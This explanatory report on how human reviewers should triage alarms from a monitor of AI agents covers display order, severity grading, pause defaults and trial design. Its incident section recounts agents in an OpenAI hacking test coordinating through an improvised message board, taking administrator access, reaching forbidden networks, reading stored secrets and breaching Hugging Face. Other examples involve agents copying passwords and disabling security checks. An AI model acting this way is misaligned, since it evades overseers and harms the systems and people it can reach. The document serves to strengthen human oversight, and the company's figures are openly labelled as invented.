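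In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such procedures, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then the best replacement. A simulated AI was right about the first part 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

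| Help | Right ingredient when the AI was right | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Any of the three forcing procedures | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

The approximate figures follow from the other two columns. Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. Their accuracy also seems to have fallen by about five points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three procedures.

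On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. Even the company's high band, at 60%, is below that. But people who know that most alarms are false would probably trust the monitor less than these participants trusted the AI, so forcing would prevent fewer errors.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. To test the effect of order, the study showed eleven of them the AI's output from the start and had the other eight record provisional diagnoses first. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked those scoring at least 60% with a red triangle.

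A finding with a score of 61% is barely more likely to be present than one at 59%, so any big difference in how often people diagnose the two must come mostly from the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI first diagnosed 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who answered first diagnosed 40% and 25%. The company's bands could have the same effect on alarms just above or below a boundary.

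Radiologists who saw the AI's output first were right on 91% of findings, and those who answered before seeing it were right on 90%. On findings that experts usually agree about, those who answered first were less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). The study had so few radiologists that chance could explain these differences.

More recent trials give the evidence-first sequence mixed support. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 doctors worked on written patient cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored close to 90% on its own,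 so following it was usually a good idea, unlike following the average alarm in the company's queue.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a more favourable result with two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. The 130 participants averaged 33% without help, 49% when ChatGPT's help was available from the start, and 67% when they could answer alone first. This shows that a first attempt can make people use good advice more. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject bad advice.

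### Clinging to the first answer

Asking for a provisional judgement creates a new anchor, the reviewer's own answer. Radiologists in Fogliato's study changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements after seeing the AI's output. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds about 5% of the time, although it was more accurate than they were overall. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI than radiologists who saw its output first. For findings that the radiologists saw but the AI did not flag, the rates were 6% and 11% respectively.

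Doctors in Everett's trial revised their answers much more readily than Fogliato's radiologists. After they saw the AI's response, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12. They had to state whether they were keeping or revising their answers, and the AI usually gave them a comparison of the two opinions with criticisms of each, while the radiologists saw only flags and scores. This suggests showing the reviewer the monitor's reasons as well as its verdict at the second step.

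It may also help to ask for a probability. Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A reviewer who moves from 5% to 10% after seeing a band of 15% has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts had an average weight of 0.51 on a normalised version of this measure, so they gave the AI about as much influence as their own first assessment. They relied on it more under time pressure. A yes-or-no answer can hide a partial revision, because a reviewer who moves from 5% to 10% still answers "no".

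However, reviewers may change an answer because they trust the AI rather than because they have rethought the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. The display could therefore ask a reviewer who changes an answer to select the step in the record that prompted the change.

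The monitor can become anchored too. In Everett's trial, the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. Even so, it gave all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it answered first. The company should save the monitor's verdict before the reviewer answers and keep the reviewer's answer out of the monitor's input. Otherwise the monitor may repeat the reviewer's answer, and the reviewer may mistake this for independent agreement.

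### Extra time and who benefits

Asking reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's may add little time. Fogliato's two groups took almost the same time per X-ray, 189 seconds when they saw the AI's answer first and 191 when they saw it second, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Everett's doctors took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, or 92 seconds longer once the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. At 116 alarms a day, an extra 92 seconds each would add about three hours.

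Users may resent even a small delay. Fogliato's radiologists rated the AI's help with speed at 4.2 out of 7 when they saw its advice first and 2.5 when they answered first. Buçinca's participants found the forcing procedures more complex than an immediate suggestion. Those who liked and trusted a design most also tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to choosing a design.

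Forcing may also benefit mainly reviewers who enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues divided people by this trait, called "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the full task from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others, success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the first part of the task, finding the ingredient, so the gap may appear mostly when the task is hard.

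### Making the reviewer ask for the verdict

Showing the verdict only on request takes the least time, but the company can't control which reviewers see it. *Thinking Twice* indirectly tested this, because people whose help was available from the start still had to click to get it. The 41 people in that group made 26 requests, so at least 15 never asked, although the answers were always right. Another group, 39 people who could first answer alone, made 52 requests. A reviewer who feels sure that a true alarm is false has little reason to click. The company could allow requests but show the verdict automatically if the reviewer is about to close an alarm in the high band.

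Other kinds of friction can fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a monitor that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them. People followed the chatbot's steering in 71.7% of decisions without the monitor and in 53.7% with a plain warning at the moment of manipulation. A version that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit over no monitor. Each group had only 30 people, so the study may have missed a modest effect from the written reply. Still, the result is a reason to keep the provisional judgement short, perhaps one click and a probability.

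### A second reviewer who never sees the verdict

British breast screening provides a large natural comparison for the two-reviewer sequence, because two people read each mammogram and only some second readers can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed records of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, where a further review settled every disagreement. When the first reader recalled a woman for more tests, second readers were more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. When they agreed, the case skipped the further review that might have corrected a mistake.

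When second readers were blinded, the odds of a recall were about 8% lower, and the number of cancers found did not clearly change. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blinding and 20.6% without. The gain is small, and because the study was observational, other differences between the readings could explain some of it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blinded readers recalled more women and found more cancers, so the effect probably depends on how a programme handles disagreements. It also notes that British software lets second readers unblind themselves. The company's software should lock the verdict until the second reviewer has decided.

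The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision either, since it may only repeat the monitor's verdict. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found that people treat a first reading by an AI differently from one by a person. Four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or another radiologist. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, their odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high when the AI had read first. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading, and 13.6% when they did not.

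Adding a blind second review to every alarm in the queue would take the company about 30 extra hours a day. Adding it only in the high band would take about four, with three hours for the second reviews and one for a third person to work on five disagreements. These estimates assume that reviewers who see the verdict confirm 85% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, that blind reviewers confirm 70% and 10%, and that the two make their errors independently. They would then disagree on about 36% of true alarms and 26% of false ones. Both would wrongly dismiss the same 4.5% of true alarms, or more in practice, because people who read the same record tend to miss the same things.

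### Mixing in sessions that the monitor would not have sent

Even a blind reviewer knows that the session was selected for review. The company can weaken this cue by adding some unflagged sessions to the queue and telling reviewers that it does so. A reviewer then can't assume that the monitor flagged the session on the screen.

The added sessions have to look like alarms. An ordinary session with no sensitive actions would be easy to recognise, and it would be difficult to prepare a convincing evidence panel for it. It would be better to draw from the roughly 1,900 alarms a day that the second check discards, since the monitor has already selected evidence for them and the system as a whole has cleared them. Reviewing 25 of these a day takes five hours, which the company might spend anyway to find out which real problems the second check discards. The company must hide the band and the second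 check's decision until the reviewer has answered.

Adding 25 discarded alarms lowers the share of real cases in the queue from about 14% to 11%, which weakens the cue but doesn't remove it. The company would need a queue of 160,000 sessions a day to bring the share down to the base rate of one in 10,000.

Because of the prevalence effect, dilution also makes reviewers more likely to miss real cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found that radiologists flagged cancer much more readily when half the women in a set of mammograms had it. Reading that set without AI, radiologists detected 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had detected 61% and cleared 98% on the same mammograms. In the bell-curve model, the criterion was 0.89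 in the original screening and −0.22 in the later reading. Discrimination also differed, so the mix of cases was probably not the only cause.

If dilution changes only the reviewers' criterion for confirming an alarm, it makes the company worse off. Suppose reviewers confirm 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, and dilution makes them more reluctant, so they confirm only 65% of the true ones. With d′ unchanged, they would confirm 7.7% of the false ones. Each day they would avoid 2.3 false confirmations but miss 0.8 more real cases. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false confirmation, those misses are as bad as eight false confirmations. Dilution is worthwhile only if it makes reviewers examine the evidence better.

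The company could offset the dilution by including the solved cases that Epping and colleagues' experiments support. Ten of these, five of them real, would bring the share of real cases back to 14% and add two hours of work. Breast-screening research gives some idea of the harm dilution does, but the benefit of weakening the cue is still a guess, so the company should start by adding only a few sessions.

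### Which alarms justify the delay

Suppose that answering first reduces the expected cost of a reviewer's mistakes by g per alarm but delays the response by t minutes. If p is the chance that the alarm is real and r is the harm that real misbehaviour adds each minute, the delay is worthwhile when

g > p × r × t

This leaves out the reviewer's time. Suppose answering first lowers the share of false alarms confirmed from 20% to 12% and the share of true alarms confirmed from 85% to 82%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false confirmation, g is about 0.07 false confirmations in the low band, 0.02 in the medium band and −0.15 in the high band. It was also negative in the high band for adding an innocent reading.

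With a delay of a minute and a half, a medium-band alarm should open with the verdict if the misbehaviour could do the full damage of a missed incident within about 100 minutes, for example when an agent is already deleting backups. The reviewer needs to know the suspected misbehaviour at once, and the plain warnings in *AI Watchdog* worked without any extra step. Once somebody has stopped the agent, there is time for a second reviewer to judge the case without seeing the verdict.

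High-band alarms should generally open with the verdict too. The company could add a blind second reviewer when a mistaken confirmation would be hard to undo, such as before it shuts down an agent that a hospital depends on. For low-band alarms, showing the evidence first stops reviewers from seeing "3%" and closing the case unread, but it would take nearly two extra hours a day. If the company has decided that misses in this band are not serious enough to investigate, it should not spend that time.

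The choice is less clear for the credential alarm. If the record shows that somebody has started using the exposed password, the alarm should open with the verdict. Otherwise another minute and a half will rarely matter, so the reviewer first sees the evidence panel with its neutral label, chooses "real", "acceptable" or "can't tell yet", and gives a probability. The display then reveals the medium band and the two-sided explanation, and the reviewer keeps or changes the answer. A reviewer who first chose "can't tell yet" can message the developer without having to take back an earlier opinion.

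## Saying how serious the case is and what to do next

A reviewer can work out what an agent did and still choose the wrong response. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity in the environment where the company trains and tests its models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. Agents in the test were using a shared piece of software as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

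### What people knew at the time

The June alarm was one of several signs, and people who saw one sign did not always know about the others.

| Date | What people at OpenAI found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
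| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using the message board and reaching other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared software | OpenAI took the software offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

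The June responders probably knew less than this table suggests. Agents had gained administrator access on 26 June, a day before the alarm, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only in July. The alarm was also harder to judge because agents in a hacking test are supposed to find and exploit weaknesses, so some aggressive behaviour would have looked normal. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue.

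The two accounts OpenAI published on the same day in August differ slightly in how they judge the company's response to early signals. The technical report says some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". Sabin (2026) is harsher, writing in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

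Anyone who knows about the breach will see the earlier signs as leading to it. The people on call saw them among other alarms, most of which were presumably harmless. A fairer way to judge their decisions would be to collect every alarm from those weeks that looked as bad as the June one, and count how many tests OpenAI would have stopped unnecessarily if it had stopped a test for each one.

### What a better display could have changed

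A display can supply the information that was missing in some of the failures, but others needed a rule or a person with the authority to act.

| Problem | What a display could add | What needed a rule or authority |
|---|---|---|
| The May observation did not reach the leaders who needed it | A link to earlier reports about the same software | A duty to record such observations where responders can find them |
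| On-call staff advised continuing in June | What the agents could reach, and what was still running | A list of behaviours that require a pause |
| Leaders in July did not know about the message board | The findings from 27 June | A named person responsible for the whole case |
| Stopping the tests took more than five hours on 19 July | The test runs behind the alarm | Permission to stop them, and a switch that works |

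The July gap is the easiest to blame on poor information. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know it existed. Both cases involved the same software, so searching for its name could have linked them. Rebuilding the software erased the message board, but agents had made a new one by 8 July. If the leaders had known that agents were using the software to communicate, they might have kept the tests off until they could prevent it.

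On 19 July, responders did not at first know which runs to stop, because the alarm concerned accounts and OpenAI connected it to the hacking test only later. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, almost three hours before responders began stopping the tests. An alarm should therefore list the sessions that triggered it and are still running.

A better display is less likely to have changed the decision on 27 June. The on-call staff already knew about the message board, which was the central fact, and still advised continuing. They might have seen a pattern if the display had linked to the May observation, but a rule on when to escalate would have been more reliable. OpenAI is now writing such rules, and the planned triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around security boundaries. The plan will also specify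 which teams must respond and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

A display can put those rules to use by naming the person who has the authority and giving them a way to act. From the events of June and July, a reviewer needs at least:

- the severity, kept apart from the confidence
- related earlier signals
- what is still running
- what can still be undone
- who may stop it
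- what happens if nobody decides.

### Grading severity

Hospitals already use separate grades for severity and confidence. Software that checks prescriptions relies on databases of drugs that interact harmfully. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares three databases that grade the severity of each interaction and the quality of the evidence for it, and list what the doctor should do. These correspond to a monitor's severity, confidence and recommended action.

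The severity grade and the recommended action often don't match. Across 130 prescriptions, one database found 766 possible drug interactions and classed 343 of them as "major", but it recommended avoiding the combination in only 30 cases. It usually recommended monitoring the patient instead. A display that showed only "major" would make many of these combinations look forbidden.

Severity grades also depend heavily on who sets them. On the same prescriptions, another database classed only 64 of its 1,172 interactions as major, or 5.5%, compared with 45% in the first database. If the invented company's monitor gave its top grade at the first database's rate, about 52 of the 116 daily alarms would carry it, compared with about six at the second's rate.

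To make grades more consistent, the company can define them by outcome. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* suggests borrowing an index that classifies medication errors by what happened to the patient. Similarly, the company could grade an alarm about an agent by what the company would lose if the alarm were right, such as an hour of one developer's work, a day of the payment service, or customers' money.

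Judging how serious a case is takes local knowledge. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, experts noted that database vendors have to grade interactions for a generic patient because they don't know the real one. Similarly, a monitor that doesn't know what a copied password opens has to grade it like any other password. The company could fix this by keeping a list of its credentials and the systems they open.

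One of the experts also thought that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. That makes sense for deciding what to prescribe, but on a monitor's display it would mix up how bad the behaviour is with how easy it is to respond. A reviewer can weigh the two better if they appear separately.

The experts found no agreement on how many levels to use. The US Veterans Administration has two, "critical" and "significant", while another proposal has five. A company could sensibly have one level for each response it is prepared to make. If it would treat "high" and "very high" alarms identically, separating them only creates disagreements between reviewers that don't affect the response.

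### Do severity tiers change what people do?

*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarises a study by Paterno and others that supports the use of severity tiers. The study compared drug-interaction alerts at two hospitals in 2004. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital where the software sorted alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital where it did not.

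The difference is large enough to matter, but the tiers may not explain all of it. The study did not assign tiers at random, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways. A rate of exactly 100% also suggests that the software may have prevented clinicians from going ahead. If so, the figure is not evidence that a label improves clinicians' judgement.

Tiers can also reduce attention to the lowest-tier alarms, as the likelihood grades did in the chemical-plant experiment. The company can accept this if missing a low-severity case does little harm.

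### When to interrupt someone

An interruptive alert stops a person's work until they respond, unlike quieter alerts such as the drug warnings at the hospital in Seoul. Some hospitals make interruptions harder to dismiss. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a system in Japan that required a password to override an alert.

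People sometimes prefer to be interrupted. Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017), in *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, asked 28 Dutch family doctors about 20 rules for treating older patients. For each rule, the doctors could choose an interruptive reminder, such as a pop-up, a quieter one, such as an item on a to-do list, or both. They chose only the interruptive kind 54% of the time, only the quieter kind 35%, and both 12%. The share choosing only the interruptive kind ranged from 7% to 75% depending on the rule.

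When doctors wanted a reminder, their most common reason, given nearly three-quarters of the time, was that they were responsible for the action. They said rapid action was needed only 11% of the time. The survey covered a system they had not yet used, so it doesn't show whether pop-ups would have improved their care, but it suggests that people tolerate an interruption better when the task is theirs. An alarm about a running agent should therefore interrupt someone who has the authority to stop it, because anyone else could only look for a person who does.

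The company should interrupt people when waiting would make the outcome worse, and leave other alarms in the queue, with the most serious near the top. If an agent is slowly sending out customer records, the harm so far may be moderate, but every minute adds to it, so the alarm justifies an interruption. If an agent has already deleted a database and its session is over, the case is very serious, but a half-hour wait may change little, so the alarm can stay in the queue.

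Harm can continue after a session ends. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that reviewed sessions after they had finished, when there was no agent left to stop. But in the credential session, 400 people can read the password for as long as the file stays in the shared folder. "Still running" should therefore cover anything that continues to expose the company to harm, including files, accounts and scheduled jobs an agent left behind.

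### Linking an alarm to earlier ones

Earlier alarms can make a new one more worrying, but how much depends on whether they have a common cause. Suppose three alarms about the same agent each have a 15% chance of being real. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. If one innocent cause, such as a backup job, would explain all three, the chance stays close to 15%.

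An alarm history is more useful if it shows what each reviewer checked and found, since verdicts alone don't help a reviewer tell these situations apart. For example, if the developer confirmed asking for the first copy but never answered about the second, the second alarm is still open to doubt.

The history should also include observations that never became alarms. The May observation at OpenAI came from a team that saw the behaviour first-hand. If the team had mentioned it only in a private chat, a display could not have linked to it. A company could give staff a short form for reporting odd behaviour and make the reports searchable by agent, software and type of behaviour. Reports shouldn't have to fit an existing category, because OpenAI found that new kinds of agent behaviour did not always fit the usual definitions of a safety or security incident.

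### Choosing what happens if nobody decides

Under a "continue unless proven" default, the agent keeps working until a reviewer establishes that it misbehaved. Under "pause unless refuted", it stops unless the reviewer establishes that the alarm is false. The two defaults lead to different results only when the reviewer can't tell whether the agent misbehaved, which is common with alarms like the credential one.

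OpenAI has adopted a version of "pause unless refuted" for the most severe alarms from the monitors that read its models' reasoning. These alarms page responders at any hour, and OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

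To compare the defaults, suppose the developer in the credential session has given the agent another task, so it is still running and can still read the settings file. The reviewer asks the developer about the copy. In two-thirds of such cases, the answer resolves the question after 30 minutes. In the rest, resolving it takes another four hours. Pausing an innocent agent loses an hour of work to the restart, plus an hour for every hour of the pause. A misbehaving agent does damage equivalent to h hours of work for every hour it runs.

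Of 100 medium-band alarms, 15 are real and 85 are false. After 30 minutes, 5 real and about 28 false ones remain unsettled. The total costs, in hours of work, are:

continue unless proven = (15 × 0.5 + 5 × 4) × h = 27.5h

pause after 30 minutes unless refuted = 15 × 0.5 × h + 28.3 × (1 + 4) = 7.5h + 142

pause at once = 85 × (1 + 0.5) + 28.3 × 4 = 241

| Damage per hour | Continue unless proven | Pause after 30 minutes | Pause at once |
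|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours of work | 55 | 157 | 241 |
| 10 hours of work | 275 | 217 | 241 |
| 50 hours of work | 1,375 | 517 | 241 |

In the medium band, the 30-minute rule loses the least of the three rules when a misbehaving agent does about 7 to 13 hours' worth of damage an hour. Below that range, letting the agent continue loses less, and above it, 30 minutes is too long to wait. The range is 40 to 75 hours' worth an hour in the low band and about 50 to 95 minutes' worth an hour in the high band. The company therefore needs to know both severity and confidence to choose a default.

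These figures also explain why OpenAI limits its rule to the most severe alarms. If it applied the rule to all 116 daily alarms, about 39 would remain unsettled after 30 minutes, and 33 of those would be false. Pausing the agents behind those 33 false alarms would waste about 167 hours of work a day, and developers would soon demand exceptions.

OpenAI's rule may also allow more than 30 minutes of damage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, and the responders then have another 30 minutes to decide. If a misbehaving agent did 50 hours' worth of damage every hour, an hour's delay would raise the middle option's total from 517 hours to 892.

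### What counts as refuting an alarm

The 30-minute rule depends on what responders accept as proof that an alarm is false. On 27 June, the security tool correctly detected suspicious activity. Responders explained the activity as part of a hacking test, but taking part in the test did not give the agents permission to leave its boundaries. To refute an alarm, the reviewer has to establish that somebody authorised the behaviour, not just explain it.

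A deadline can also encourage reviewers to dismiss an alarm on weak evidence. With two minutes left, a reviewer who doesn't want to stop a colleague's work may accept the first plausible innocent explanation. The software could reduce this risk by cancelling the pause only after the reviewer supplies evidence, such as the developer's reply or the rule that allows the action, rather than a guess like "Probably part of the test."

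The rule might have made a big difference on 19 July. A pause by 12:33 would have come more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets, if responders knew which test to pause. It is less clear that the rule would have applied on 27 June, because that alarm came from a security tool and somebody would have had to grade it as one of the most severe. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. The June alarm reached people two weeks before the breach, so an early warning would not have been enough by itself.

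There should also be a default for restarting agents. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding the July compromise, and agents had internet access again a day later. A paused agent should stay paused until a named person records what has changed since the alarm. For a false alarm, the record could be as brief as "the developer confirmed the request".

### Recording why the reviewer decided

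Many hospital systems ask doctors for a reason when they override an alert, and the answers show that an override doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them, and the most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%).

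In about 60% of the overrides, the doctors said they would do what the alert advised. If they always did, they disregarded only about 37% of the alerts, not 92%. But they selected that response from a menu, and selecting it doesn't prove they followed the advice.

The company's software should therefore track a promised follow-up as a task. If a reviewer chooses "continue and ask the developer", the alarm should stay open and return if the developer hasn't answered within a set time. A reviewer who lets a test continue could also state what would reverse that decision, for example "stop if agents reach the internet". A condition like this on 27 June would have given the next responders something specific to check.

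Recorded reasons can be wrong even when the decisions are right. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms. The analysts decided whether each case was a true or false alarm and explained why in their own words. 83% of their decisions were right, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause.

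More than half of the correct decisions had a wrong or imprecise explanation, even assuming that every correct explanation went with a correct decision. Neither expertise nor self-confidence indicated whose explanations were accurate. The analysts sometimes said that information was missing although they had all the necessary tools, so it may have been available but hard to find.

One case, like the June alarm, was hard to judge without context. The company's own scheduled security scan had set off 15 alerts about suspicious network activity. The centre's equipment database identified the source. An analyst who knew this could easily dismiss the alerts, which otherwise looked worth investigating. An analyst could also correctly dismiss them on a hunch, but the written reason would then mislead the next person who relied on it.

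The study covered 12 people at one centre, and Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that the results apply elsewhere. Still, the results are good grounds for not treating past reviewers' reasons as established facts. If the company uses those reasons to suppress future alarms, a correct dismissal with a wrong reason could hide a real case. For instance, if a reviewer wrote "the agent was running a backup" when the developer had actually asked for one copy, somebody might silence all alarms about backups.

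There is little evidence that writing a reason makes the current reviewer more careful. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit. The reason mainly helps the next reviewer, so it can be short: a choice from a list, a link to the step or message that decided the case, and a note of anything still unchecked. At 30 seconds per alarm, this would take the company about an hour a day.

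### An action panel for the credential alarm

The best first step is to restrict access to the file, because pausing the agent would not protect the password it has already copied. Restricting access takes seconds and is easy to reverse, and a false alarm would only delay the colleague who needed the file. Unlike deleting the file, it also preserves the evidence. The company could let software do this before a reviewer opens the alarm.

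Once the file is closed, the remaining danger is what the agent might do while it can still read the settings file. If the company values that at about 10 hours of work an hour, the 30-minute default is the cheapest for a medium-band alarm. The action panel could then read:

| Field | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Severity | High: the password opens the payments database |
| Earlier signals | Two alarms about this agent this month. In one, the developer confirmed asking for a copy. In the other, nobody recorded a check. |
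| Still running | The agent is working on a new task and can read the settings file |
| Done automatically | Software restricted the shared file at 14:02. Nobody has deleted it. |
| Can be undone | The file restriction and a pause are both reversible. If someone has already read the password, only changing it will help. |
| Who may act | You may pause the agent. The payments team must approve a password change, because other services use the password. |
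| If nobody decides | The agent pauses at 14:32 |
| Recommended action | Ask the developer about the copy, and ask the payments team to schedule a password change |

The recommendation to change the password is sound even if the alarm is false, so the reviewer can protect the database without first working out the agent's motives.

The monitor should show its recommended action and confidence band only after the reviewer has made a provisional judgement, because the recommended action reveals what the monitor suspects. Earlier reviewers' decisions should also wait until then. The other fields can appear from the start, since the reviewer needs to know that the agent is running and when it will stop, even before knowing whether it misbehaved.

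## Testing whether the display improves decisions

Much of the display for the credential alarm is based on experiments with X-rays, mazes and news headlines. The company can test whether the display helps people who review AI agents by giving its reviewers alarms with known answers and counting their mistakes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of effective oversight. People can take over when an AI system fails at the lowest level, and can detect its errors at the next. At the highest, people and AI together do better than either would alone. The company should aim for the highest level, because its reviewers' 23 hours of work a day achieve nothing if they do no better than the monitor would by itself.

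### How to run the trial

Suppose the company wants to know whether adding the two-sided explanation to the evidence panel improves decisions. It could run the trial in six steps:

1. Decide in advance what to measure, and how many false confirmations a missed incident is worth.
2. Collect past alarms and staged cases, and have people outside the trial establish the right answers, using information that reviewers lack, such as the developer's reply.
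3. Include true alarms, false alarms and misbehaviour that the monitor missed.
4. Assign displays at random, so that each reviewer uses both displays but never sees the same case twice, and each case appears equally often with each display.
5. Give reviewers their usual tools and 12 minutes per alarm, and withhold the answers until the end.
6. Report the results separately for cases where the monitor was right and cases where it was wrong.

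Past reviewers' verdicts can't serve as the right answers, because reviewers in the trial would then score well by repeating old mistakes. The fourth step matters because cases differ in difficulty. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. A display tested on more of the easy cases would look better than it was. Half the reviewers should start with each display, since people also improve with practice.

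The trial can include two kinds of miss. In a partial miss, the monitor flags the password copy but not the disabled security check. These cases test whether the display narrows the reviewer's search. In a complete miss, the monitor doesn't flag a bad session at all. Reviewers don't normally see unflagged sessions, so complete misses belong in the trial only if the company plans to mix such sessions into the queue.

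### What to compare the display with

Comparing two displays shows which is better, but the better one may still lead to worse decisions than having no display or no reviewer. The trial therefore needs a group of reviewers who have only the session record and ordinary search tools. It also needs a result for the monitor alone, which the company can calculate by applying a fixed rule to the monitor's scores.

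The next table uses the company's three confidence bands and assumes that a miss is ten times as bad as a false confirmation. In the invented results, reviewers confirm 60% of true alarms and 15% of false ones when they see only the record, 70% and 10% with the evidence panel, and 80% and 10% with both the panel and the two-sided explanation.

| Who decides | Real cases missed a day | False alarms confirmed a day | Cost, in false confirmations |
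|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone, acting on the high band | 7 | 6 | 76 |
| Monitor alone, acting on the high and medium bands | 2 | 34 | 54 |
| Reviewers with the record only | 6.4 | 15 | 79 |
| Reviewers with the evidence panel | 4.8 | 10 | 58 |
| Reviewers with the panel and explanation | 3.2 | 10 | 42 |

Reviewers do clearly better with the evidence panel than with the bare record, but still slightly worse than a rule that acts automatically on every high and medium alarm. They do better than the monitor alone only when they have the explanation, and a trial that compared only the record and the panel would have missed this.

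If reviewers give a provisional answer before they see the monitor's verdict, the company can also measure how they respond to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review two measures for this:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

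Suppose that, with the current display, reviewers accept 60% of the monitor's correct alarms and reject 60% of its false ones. A new display that raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 40% has made the monitor more persuasive. A display that helps reviewers judge the alarms should raise at least one rate without lowering the other.

### Measures that are easier to collect

Surveys of trust and satisfaction are quick and cheap, but they can favour the worse display. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed 102 people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. People answered either without AI, with a simulated AI's recommendation, or with both a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation either listed the ingredients the AI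 had recognised or showed four meals it had classed as similar.

| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
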